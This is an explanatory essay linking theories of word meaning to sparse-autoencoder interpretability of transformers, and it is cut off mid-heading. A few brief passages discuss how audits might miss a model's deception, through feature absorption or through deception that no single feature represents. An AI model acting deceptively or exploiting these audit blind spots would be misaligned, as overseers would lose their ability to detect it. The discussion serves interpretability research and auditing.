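The content of a sentence is rarely what a speaker wants to get across, but Cappelen and Lepore argue that it is useful because people are often ignorant or mistaken about each other. A hearer may not know what the speaker believes, remembers or can see, and someone writing an article knows almost nothing about its readers. Yet people in very different situations can all say that Napoleon was short, and someone who heard none of those conversations can report that they all said it. If everything people said depended on intentions, background knowledge and earlier conversation, which are never quite the same, they would hardly ever say the same thing twice.

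Minimalists conclude that a sentence must have a minimal content that any competent speaker can grasp without knowing the context, though this content is only a starting point. A hearer who learns that someone is tall, but not compared with whom, at least knows that the speaker was talking about that person's height rather than an unrelated subject.

In an earlier book, they also argued that grasping content would take a miracle if it depended on all the factors contextualists list. Davies replies convincingly that the list contains factors that could matter in some context, but a hearer needs to know only those that matter in the current one.

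The argument from shared content is better. People's ability to communicate across contexts is good evidence that something stays constant, but it doesn't show what minimalists need, which is that the constant part is enough to make a sentence true or false. Travis also gives hearers a starting point, since he thinks words have constant meanings that limit what people can use them to say.

#### Two tests for context-sensitive words

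Cappelen and Lepore also offer tests for whether a word's content really varies. The first is whether another speaker can report what was said using the same word. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich can't report this by saying "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa", because "I" would now refer to Rich. But if someone discussing giraffes says "Rudolf is tall", someone who doesn't know that Rudolf is a giraffe can truly report, "She said that Rudolf is tall."

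The second test collects several statements into one. Suppose "Yesterday John left" was true on one occasion and "Yesterday Bill left" was true on another. It doesn't follow that anyone can truly say "Yesterday John and Bill left", since the two may have left on different days. With "tall", however, we seem able to conclude from separate remarks about mountains, basketball players and skyscrapers that Mount Everest, Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building are all tall. If so, "tall" has the same content in all three remarks.

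The tests work well on "I" and "yesterday", but they are less reliable on the disputed words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person reporting a remark often knows what the original conversation was about, and this knowledge may make the report sound true. Suppose Mary said "Anna is ready" about an exam, and the person repeating it thinks Mary meant ready to go out. Contextualists doubt that the report is then true, and the argument comes down to conflicting intuitions. In *Moderately Sensitive Semantics*, Leslie (2007) is sympathetic to the general approach but argues that Cappelen and Lepore's list of context-sensitive words is so short because they misapply their own tests.

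In the painted leaves example, the decorator could tell the chemist, "Pia said that her leaves are green". The report would pass the test, but the chemist would then drive over to collect useless leaves.

#### Giraffes, and whether more slots would help

Cappelen and Lepore reject the objection that nothing can be simply tall, only tall for a giraffe or tall for a building. They reply that "tall for a giraffe" is no clearer. One can measure a giraffe to the tip of its snout or its ear, with its neck stretched or relaxed. The comparison might be with living giraffes, French giraffes or every giraffe that has ever lived. If vagueness about what it takes to be tall shows that "tall" lacks a content, then "tall for a giraffe" lacks one too. They conclude that explaining what tallness is belongs to metaphysics, and that in semantics it is enough to say that "tall" applies to tall things.

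This is a strong argument against trying to fix the problem by adding slots, but it supports Travis about as much as it supports Cappelen and Lepore, since he would agree that each new specification leaves further questions open. They disagree about what to conclude from this: Cappelen and Lepore say that "tall" has a content that nobody needs to spell out, while Travis says that a meaning that leaves this much open hasn't settled what would make the sentence true.

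#### Borg's literal content

Emma Borg's minimalism says more about what the literal contents are. Contextualists treat "Mary is ready" as evidence that some sentences have no complete content, because people can't tell whether it is true without knowing what Mary is supposed to be ready for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borg replies that "ready" always stands for a relation between a person and something the person is ready for, so the sentence's content is that Mary is ready for something. The sentence feels incomplete because people expect to hear what that something is.

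Borg also requires that a hearer be able to work out literal content without considering what the speaker intends. This fits the theory that the mind has a separate language module, which works quickly and automatically on limited information. Competent readers can't help understanding a sentence in their language, and they can understand it while missing its point completely. On this theory, other parts of the mind work out what the speaker conveys, such as that Mary is ready for her logic exam.

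Borg's approach gives a stable meaning that people can work out by rule, but she accepts that "Mary is ready for something" is almost trivially true. A feature label could be stable in the same way. The overly broad labels that Paulo and colleagues found might be correct in every context only because they contain so little information.

Recanati objects that minimal contents have no psychological reality, since a hearer needn't entertain them at any stage of understanding. Cappelen and Lepore answer that minimal contents are real enough because they serve as a fallback. They add that Recanati's own notion of what is said depends on facts about the speaker and hearer that neither fully knows. This dispute is hard to settle by studying people, because we can't easily inspect the stages by which a person understands a sentence, as we can with a language model.

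### What a transformer stores and what it changes

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. Grindrod asks which theory of meaning this design most resembles, and focuses on two parts of it. The first is the *token embedding*, a vector that the model assigns to a token regardless of context, so "rock" starts with the same vector in every sentence. The second is *self-attention*, which replaces each vector with a new one that depends on the surrounding text.

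In simplified form, the model multiplies each vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at position i with the key at every position j, and converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The new vector is the weighted sum of the values:

new vector at i = a_i1·v₁ + a_i2·v₂ + … + a_in·v_n

In an invented example, suppose each vector has one number for geology and one for music, and values are the same as embeddings. "Rock" starts at (0.5, 0.5), "granite" at (1, 0) and "guitar" at (0, 1). With a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.4 on its neighbour, "rock" becomes (0.7, 0.3) next to "granite" and (0.3, 0.7) next to "guitar". A real model repeats this process many times. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 separate sets of weights. The resulting vectors are called *contextualised embeddings*.

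#### Grindrod's argument

Grindrod first argues that transformers are contextualist. Nothing in the design limits which parts of the context can affect a word or how, because the model learns this in training. The change is also modulation rather than saturation, because a token embedding doesn't need a slot for attention to alter it, and attention alters practically every word.

Grindrod rejects the suggestion that transformers are eliminativist. The suggestion rests on the fact that a token embedding comes from the model's exposure to past uses, much like Hintzman's memories. Grindrod replies that attention turns vectors into vectors, so if token embeddings are only records of use and therefore not meanings, the contextualised embeddings aren't meanings either, and the model never understands anything.

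He also rejects radical contextualism. Token embeddings have the same number of dimensions as contextualised ones, so they don't seem to be the wrong kind of thing. They also carry a good deal of meaning by themselves. In BERT, an early Google transformer, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses", "dog", "cattle", "cow" and "bike". Other researchers found that in some multilingual models, a word's closest neighbours are often its translations. Another group used the distance between a word's contextualised embedding and its token embedding to help predict idiomatic uses.

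So transformers have something like the standing word meanings that minimalists propose, but they don't fit minimalism either. Minimalists think sentences have constant meanings too, and a transformer's embeddings for "Birds fly" change if the text before it is "London is the capital of France." Grindrod concludes that transformers combine the two sides, because each word has a standing meaning but context changes it so thoroughly that it almost never appears unaltered in the resulting interpretation.

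He reaches a similar conclusion about words with several senses. A token embedding acts as a core meaning, which context can move to any of infinitely many points in a region of the space. Surprisingly, this applies even to unrelated meanings, such as the geological and musical senses of "rock", which a lexicographer would separate before almost any others. The word's neighbours in BERT include "stone", "boulder" and "cliff" along with "pop" and "punk", so one vector covers both senses.

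#### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on treating contextualised embeddings as meanings. Grindrod says this is controversial, and offers a weaker reading on which transformers are only a model of how interpretation could work. Even on this reading, if a system with unrestricted modulation can handle language this well, it is harder to argue that such modulation would make communication impossible. But his case against eliminativism needs the assumption that the embeddings are meanings, because it works by showing what follows if they aren't.

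Having the same number of dimensions is also weak evidence that two vectors are the same kind of thing. All the activations along a transformer's main pathway have the same number of dimensions, including those near the end, which mostly serve to predict the next token. A list of 768 numbers could represent a word at one layer and a guess about the next word at another. The evidence from neighbours and translations is more persuasive.

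Grindrod also sets aside the *feed-forward layers*, which process each position separately after attention has mixed in the context. These layers can change a word's vector in ways that depend on that context, so including them would probably strengthen the case that context alters everything. But it would make the account on which attention adjusts a core meaning less complete, because much of the adjusting might happen in the feed-forward layers.

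### From words to features

Grindrod's standing meanings belong to words, and SAE features are not equivalent to them. A token embedding is part of the model, which looks it up every time the word appears. Analysts propose features to describe the model, which would work the same way if nobody had trained the SAE. Most dictionaries also describe activations from layers where attention has already mixed in the context, so their features describe the results of modulation rather than what the model started with.

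Much of the philosophical debate doesn't apply to features. Nobody utters a feature to communicate, so there is no speaker's intention to recover and no convention to break. Minimalists care a great deal about whether Pia's sentence is literally true but misleading, but that question doesn't arise for a direction in an activation.

But later layers do read activations, so one can ask whether they read a given direction in the same way each time. At the first step, they nearly do. Let x be the rest of the activation, d the feature's direction, f its strength, and W one of the matrices by which a later layer reads the activation. Then

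W(x + f·d) = Wx + f·Wd

The feature contributes f·Wd whatever else is in the activation, although this is only approximately true in most models because they rescale the activation first. The next step depends on context. If W produces the queries, the feature changes the attention score for an earlier position with key k by f·(Wd)·k. Suppose Wd is (2, 0). The score for an earlier word rises by 6f if its key is (3, 0), stays the same if its key is (0, 3), and falls by 2f if its key is (−1, 0).

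This is quite like Kaplan's "I", because the rule stays fixed while its result depends on the context. Hoang and colleagues' copying feature also fits this comparison. An auditor could use a label like "copying" if the label gave the rule and the auditor looked up the context.

Travis describes a harder case, in which no short rule is enough. A trained model's weights are fixed, so there is always some function from a feature and its context to the effect on the output. Unlike a list of past uses, this function also covers texts that nobody has tried. But the full function is the rest of the model, which an auditor can't write on a label. Whether a much shorter description is accurate enough depends on the feature.

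A researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team who works on SAEs has argued that interpretability relies on a stronger hypothesis than its evidence supports. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but it doesn't follow that they represent everything this way, or that each direction has a single meaning that one can state without describing the rest of the model. The researcher adapts Wittgenstein to suggest that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and sees no reason to expect that use to be the same everywhere.

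For example, some features in small language models help match verbs to their subjects, and within that computation they seem to represent whether a noun is singular or plural. But the texts that activate them most strongly suggest something narrower, so an analyst who labeled them from those texts would miss their role in grammar. A variable that counts the steps in a procedure would be even harder to label. Labeling methods usually examine the input and output, and the variable could have a clear function yet correspond to nothing in either.

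The researcher also questions whether a model must have a feature for everything it can do. A chess program may prefer one move because a search through thousands of positions favoured it, without representing the reason anywhere. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce without representing that goal. A model could act deceptively because of many separate habits, and a complete catalogue of its features would then have no entry for the deception. This argument concerns only what is possible, and it counts mainly against using a catalogue to show that something is absent. The researcher still considers SAEs useful for finding things that a model does represent.

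## Whether one model yields one list of features

A list of features could be incomplete but still accurate. If a model has one correct list, each dictionary trained on that model should contain part of it, and an entry in one dictionary should usually appear in others. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries for text embeddings and found a shared core and many unmatched entries. Other groups have made similar comparisons on the activations inside language models, which auditors use.

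### Unique, complete and atomic

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it includes every feature the model needs) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved features between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call *stitching*. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per feature, so they could add a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. The error should fall if the feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. It should rise if the smaller dictionary already covers that information, because the reconstruction then includes it twice.

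Leask and colleagues worked mainly with eight dictionaries for GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries. When they added features from the 1,536-entry dictionary to the 768-entry one, the reconstruction error tended to fall if the feature's cosine similarity to every existing entry was below 0.7, and to rise if the similarity was higher. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 features were new. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest entries in the smaller dictionary had a similarity to it of only about 0.3.

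The smaller dictionary was incomplete, but that alone isn't evidence against a single list, because a small dictionary has to omit something. The features in the larger dictionary that weren't new are a bigger problem, because some of them closely resembled several entries in the smaller one at once. This suggests that the larger dictionary had combined features instead of finding finer ones.

The sparsity penalty can cause this, for the same reason it favoured "French cuisine" over "France" plus "cooking". If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six entries covers them all, but a dictionary with an entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", can describe each coloured shape with one active feature instead of two.

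### Taking "Einstein" apart

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary instead of on activations. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 entries and described each direction with about four of them. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. It split a feature for the Android operating system into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

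Given the labels of a feature's parts and five candidate features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of ordinary dictionaries with about as many entries as there were parts, so it seems fair to describe many entries in a large dictionary as combinations of entries in a small one.

But a model can use a direction as a single unit even if it is a mixture of others, like Bushnaq's "elephant". A circuit that looks up facts about Einstein could take the whole mixture as one input. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The unexplained variance may include whatever is specific to Einstein, since most of the parts listed above apply equally to Max Planck.

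Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size produces a canonical list, and recommend trying several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two fairly small models and no very large dictionaries.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the best-known effect of dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues found that a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger dictionary split this into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is acceptable to an auditor because the narrower labels are still accurate and together cover the same cases.

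*Feature absorption*, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025) summarize it in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* with the example of one feature for words that start with the letter L and another for the token "lion". The general feature may stay inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L, because the specific feature already represents that information.

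Training rewards this, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the first number in an activation represents "starts with L" and the second represents "lion", so "lion" has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) needs both features to reproduce it, with a total strength of 2. If the "lion" entry instead points along (1, 1), that entry alone reproduces the activation, at a strength of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the penalty on total strength favours the second dictionary, in which the "L" feature is active on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion".

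A reviewer would then find the label "starts with L" correct in nearly every example they checked, because the feature is inactive on the exceptions. The same could happen to a general "deception" feature if the dictionary also had a narrower one, such as a feature for falsified test results. An auditor watching only the general feature would miss the falsified results.

### Same data, different starting point

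An auditor can at least report the choice of dictionary size. The *random seed*, which sets the SAE's initial weights, is arbitrary, so training with two different seeds should produce the same features if those features belong to the model.

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The order of entries in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they paired the entries one-to-one with an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

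Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of features without a match. With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, so some features may appear in only one run, however many others are added. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

The unmatched features had lower-scoring labels on average, but many made sense. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The closest match from the pairing had a similarity of 0.10 and was active on characters embedded in longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary would have no reason to suspect that the legal feature was missing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides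 up activations in a useful way but does not provide a universal list of what the model uses.

### Measuring consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this pessimism is premature and that researchers should report consistency routinely. Their measure pairs the entries of two dictionaries in the same one-to-one way and averages the similarity of the pairs:

consistency = (|cos(a₁, b₁)| + |cos(a₂, b₂)| + … + |cos(a_n, b_n)|) / n

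Here a₁ and b₁ are the directions of the first matched pair, a₂ and b₂ are those of the second, and so on. On Pythia 160M, they reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each position and set the rest to zero.

This figure is closer to Paulo and Belrose's 42% than it seems. If 60 of 100 pairs were identical and the other 40 had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of the features would count as shared. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half the size, compared only the decoder directions, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

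The average also combines very different values for common and rare features. Pairs in the rarest group, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 in the most common group. An auditor looking for unusual behaviour may well depend on rare features.

Matched features with high similarity seem to have similar content. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the labels of matched features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above about 0.58 scored 8.3 on average, and the least similar pairs scored 1.7, although each average covers only 20 pairs.

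In their tests on artificial data with 80 true features, an SAE with 160 entries recovered those features almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 on a version of the same measure. But two runs scored only 0.77 for agreement with each other, because the spare entries gave each run several good ways to represent the same feature. So disagreement between runs in any of these comparisons doesn't prove that there is no correct list, since every run might have found it and filled the remaining entries differently.

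Researchers don't agree on which SAEs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than the older kind, which are trained with a penalty on total feature strength, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite. A larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), supports Paulo and Belrose's finding. Fewer than 1% of features in the older kind were unstable, compared with 5% to 12% for TopK, but the older kind reconstructed activations less accurately.

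### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed, and estimated how often a feature from one run has a similar feature in another. The average was about 75%, but few features were near it. Roughly half reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 8% to 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training shrank this unstable group at first, but its share stopped falling at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

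The unstable features mostly respond to spelling. A typical label is "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable features have labels about phrases, grammatical constructions or topics such as peace and calmness. GPT-5 sorted 100 features into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone. This is mildly reassuring for audits because they usually use features for broad ideas like deception, though the study didn't test those features specifically.

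Unstable features also affect the model's predictions less on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the SAE's reconstruction and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features damaged its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency of activation. As with the atlas, though, a rare, harmful behaviour could fail to show up in an average.

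The proposed explanation for the instability, beyond simple noise, is that two runs can describe the same features with different sets of directions. Suppose several true features lie in one plane. One run could describe the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another could use 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Any point in the plane is a weighted sum of at most two directions from either set. But each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other set, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so comparing the sets entry by entry would find no matches even though both describe the same plane.

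One experiment used artificial data with 100 features, 20 of which were confined to a plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region, but by the researchers' measure that region has about 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, rather than the two of a plane. The stable features have about 620. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism may not account for every unstable feature.

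The share of unstable features also varies between models, so a figure for one model is a poor guide to another. In Gemma 2 2B, 0.5% to 4% of features were unstable, depending on the layer and the size of the dictionary, compared with 47% in one large dictionary for Pythia 160M.

### Similar dictionaries, different descriptions

These comparisons are all between lists of directions, but an auditor reads which entries are active on a given text. The active entries can differ even when the lists are alike, just as one dictionary could describe the same activation as either "French cuisine" or "France" plus "cooking".

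In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some SAE dictionaries, any encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries on some inputs. They then measured the effect on Pythia 160M with TopK SAEs that activate 40 of 4,096 features at each position. The matched directions of two runs had an average similarity of 0.81, which is about what Song and colleagues consider high. But the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either was only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 features in common.

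Nelson and colleagues raised the overlap to 0.63, or about 31 of 40, by letting strengths be negative, so that one entry can represent both a concept and its opposite. This made reconstruction slightly worse. Their variant with the most accurate reconstruction had the lowest overlap, at 0.38, so an auditor can't rely on reconstruction error alone to choose an SAE. They call consistency between runs a "bare minimum" requirement, because if two runs produce different mechanisms, at least one must be wrong.

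### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers usually defend a dictionary by its scores on standard tests instead of by its stability. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well a dictionary could score if training wasn't allowed to learn part of it. They built three such baselines, mainly for Gemma 2 2B:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
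- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions may move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide what activates each feature are random. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three kinds of tests. The interpretability test measures how well a language model can use a feature's label to predict which texts activate the feature. The probing test measures how well the single best feature identifies a property such as sentiment or the language of a text. In the causal editing test, the experimenter replaces some feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

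| Test | Fully trained | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

These results show that a good score on such tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features, because with 73,728 entries, some are bound to line up with any given property. Accurate reconstruction isn't good evidence either. Korznikov and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE on artificial data in which some features were much rarer than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

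Both baselines in the table have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines which texts activate a feature, which is what the interpretability and probing tests measure, so these results don't show that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. The soft-frozen directions also aren't very random, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature perpendicular to that starting point. The frozen encoder is the only baseline in which what activates a feature is mostly left to chance, and it did clearly worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7 for interpretability.

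The table also shows the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline achieved all three scores. Across several models, layers and kinds of SAE, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

Agreement between seeds is harder to get by chance. Two dictionaries frozen at different random directions would have almost nothing in common, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In a related check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Many features still got high-scoring labels, but the share that recurred across seeds fell sharply. Features that recur across seeds in a trained model are therefore good evidence of something in that model,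 regardless of how good their labels are.

### Whether dictionaries separate word senses

Dictionaries from different runs might still capture the same distinctions, even if their directions differ. One kind of distinction is between the senses of a word. Minegishi and colleagues tested for this with PS-Eval, which compares the word's most active feature in two sentences.

In GPT-2 small, the gains from larger dictionaries levelled off at an expansion ratio of about 64, or 49,152 entries, which is 64 for each number in the activation. The model may still have finer senses to find, because the test's labels are based on a list of senses, and any finer distinction lowers the score.

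From about the sixth of GPT-2's 12 layers, pairs with different meanings more often had different top features. However, Minegishi and colleagues point out that an SAE with random activity scores as high as possible on this measure, because its top feature almost always changes. The SAEs also reconstructed the deeper layers less accurately, so some of the separation there could be noise. SAEs trained on the output of attention had the same mixed result. Their top features differed when the meanings differed, but too often they also differed when the meaning was the same.

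The most active feature isn't always about meaning, either. When "ball" meant a formal dance, the most active feature favoured the continuations "oons" and "park", as in "balloons" and "ballpark". It seems to concern how the word might continue, but a test that uses only the top feature would still count it as a sense. Minegishi and colleagues suggest comparing the whole set of active features instead, but Nelson and colleagues' evidence suggests that this set changes a good deal between runs.

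### Citing a feature by number

Suppose an audit report states that feature 20,417 was active when a model deleted a file. The number identifies a row in one dictionary. Shuffling the rows would renumber the features without changing anything else, and retraining the dictionary would put a different feature in row 20,417. Other auditors can check the claim only if they have the same dictionary and apply it at the same layer of the same model.

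They can also ask whether the feature reappears when someone retrains the SAE with other seeds. This is feasible for a small model, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. If the feature recurs in nearly every run, it is unlikely to be an accident of initialization, though its label could still be wrong. A feature that doesn't recur can still be worth investigating.

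Instability is a bigger problem for claims that something is absent. If a third of a dictionary's features have no counterpart in eight other runs, those runs probably contain many features that this dictionary lacks, and one of those missing features might have been active. Absorption could also have kept a general feature inactive in the case being examined.

An auditor could reduce the risk by combining several dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and was more consistent. But keeping the whole pool may be safer for an audit, because the features that recur least across runs also activate less often on average, and a rare fault might activate only one of them.

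## Whether an active feature does the same thing in every context

Removing a feature could change the output differently from one prompt to the next, even if the feature recurs in nearly every dictionary and has an accurate label. An auditor who tested it on a few prompts would then be wrong about what it does elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues measured how much effects vary by removing the same feature in up to 64 contexts.

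### Removing one feature many times

Take a context in which a feature is active, with strength f and direction d. The procedure is:

1. Use the SAE to rewrite the activation, which gives the reconstruction x̂.
2. Subtract f·d from x̂, so that this feature is missing and the others are unchanged.
3. Run the rest of the model from each version and record the *logits*, which are the scores the model gives every token in its vocabulary before it converts them to probabilities.
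4. Take the difference:

effect = logits(x̂ − f·d) − logits(x̂)

Hoang and colleagues start from x̂ because a comparison with the original activation would also include the SAE's reconstruction error. The edit in step 2 has the same direction in every context, so any difference in the direction of the effects comes from the later layers.

The classification depends on the directions of a feature's effects, not their sizes. The effects form a *ray* if the average cosine similarity between pairs is at least 0.8, so removing the feature does much the same thing each time. They are *low-dimensional* if at most eight directions account for most of the variation, and *diffuse* if they spread over many more. In two rarer classes, the effects either lie on one line but point both ways or cluster around a few separate directions. A feature that fits none of these classes is *undefined*.

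### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues call a feature *value-like* if it is tied to a stored fact, like their Paris feature, and *pointer-like* if it is tied to an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, like their copying feature. The terms come from programming, where a value is a piece of data and a pointer records where data is stored.

In an invented example, a value-like feature represents France. After "The city of Paris is located in the country of", removing the feature lowers the score of "France" by 3 and raises "Japan" by 1. After a prompt about the language Parisians speak, removing it lowers "French" by 3 and raises "Spanish" by 1. The two effects have no words in common, so their cosine similarity is 0, although the feature is about France both times. If other prompts produce mixtures of these two effects, all the effects lie in one plane, so they are low-dimensional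 and an auditor could list the few words involved.

A copying feature is an example of a pointer-like feature. Suppose a prompt of random words contains "attorney impair georgia all berry" followed by "enlarged", and the pattern appears again at the end, so the model should answer "enlarged". Suppose also that removing the copying feature lowers the right answer's score by 2 and changes nothing else. Removing it then lowers the score of "enlarged" in this prompt and the score of "lamp" in a prompt where "lamp" followed the pattern. The similarity between these two effects is again 0, but now each new answer adds another direction.

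### The shapes of real effects

Hoang and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B at layer 12 with three kinds of SAE, each with about 65,000 entries. One was the older ReLU kind, one was TopK, and one was Matryoshka Batch TopK, which trains nested dictionaries of several sizes together. They used four tasks to find pointer-like features:

- **Copying.** The model repeats the word that followed a pattern, as in the example above.
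- **Word labels.** The prompt assigns labels to sets of words, such as "find" to "produce" and "smell", and the model gives the label for a set hidden among other words.
- **Fictional rules.** The prompt shows that every "storpist" is a "stopin", and the model completes the same rule for a new character.
- **Translation.** The prompt gives a few translations and asks for another. This also requires stored vocabulary, so Hoang and colleagues treat it as a mixed case.

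They kept the features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of the examples the model answered correctly. For value-like features, they used an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of features that can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris.

| Features | Number classified or undefined | Undefined | Diffuse | Low-dimensional | Ray |
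|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, ReLU | 135 | 78% | 21% | 1% | 0% |
| Pointer-like, TopK | 50 | 58% | 38% | 2% | 2% |
| Pointer-like, Matryoshka | 54 | 46% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 62% | 24% | 14% | 0.1% |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 38% | 24% | 36% | 1.2% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 43% | 26% | 30% | 0.3% |

The table omits the two rarer classes, which make up less than 1% of any row, and 8,750 value-like features that had too few measurable effects. A pointer-like feature counts once for each task it was selected for. Across the three SAEs, the diffuse share was 43% for copying (6 of 14), 31% for word labels (15 of 48), 23% for fictional rules (28 of 120) and 44% for translation (25 of 57). Nearly all the rest were undefined.

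Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like features and 25 of the 10,632 value-like ones were rays, so tying a feature to a stored fact doesn't seem to make it more likely to have one constant effect. The two kinds differ in the low-dimensional class, which contains about 19% of value-like features but only 1% of pointer-like ones.

Hoang and colleagues describe pointer-like effects as overwhelmingly diffuse. This is true of 74 of the 80 features they could classify, but another 159 fitted no class, which limits what we can conclude. The threshold for a ray is also strict. A feature whose effects had an average similarity of 0.7 would miss it, even though an auditor could still predict a good deal about what the feature does.

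"Value-like" is also a loose description of many of the features. The algorithm selected 12,900 entries from the ReLU dictionary, about a fifth of the total, and it's unlikely that they all concern countries. This may be one reason the ReLU features had less structure than the others.

### Scattered effects from a constant job

A feature can have scattered effects even if its meaning stays the same. Suppose the copying feature from the example is active in 64 prompts with 64 different answers, and removing it always lowers the right answer's score by 2. The effects are all perpendicular to one another, so their average similarity is 0, and the best eight directions account for only 8/64 of the variation, or 12.5%. The feature would look diffuse, although it does the same thing each time. The effects would look just as scattered if removing the feature lowered the score of an arbitrary word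 in each prompt.

The two features differ only if one measures each effect relative to the feature's job. For the copying feature, the score of whatever followed the pattern falls by 2 in every prompt, so the feature follows a constant rule, like Kaplan's character. Hoang and colleagues say the diffuse effects are consistent with a target that changes from prompt to prompt.

They also have some evidence that the pointer-like features are useful across different answers. Removing all nine TopK features for word labels reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The drop was larger than for the control features in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though it was only 4.3 percentage points for copying with the ReLU SAE. But these tests removed whole sets of features, so individual features could still have done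 different things in different prompts.

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, tested features one at a time. They gave Gemma 1 2B prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", where the answer is "slow", and averaged the activations at the arrows. They found a small set of SAE features that could replace this average. Adding one of these features to a prompt with no examples, such as "fast →", made the model better at predicting the right answer. Most features that strongly improved one task had little effect on unrelated ones, although some related translation tasks shared a feature.

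An antonym feature has to promote "slow" after "fast" and "cold" after "hot", so its effects on individual words will vary with context. An auditor could still predict what it does from a label like "give the opposite". The results are good evidence that some features have a constant function with varying outputs, but they are averages over many words and don't show that the function is the same for every word. The features also come from a different model than the one Hoang and colleagues used, so they don't explain any particular diffuse feature in that study.

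### Effects that vary even relative to the job

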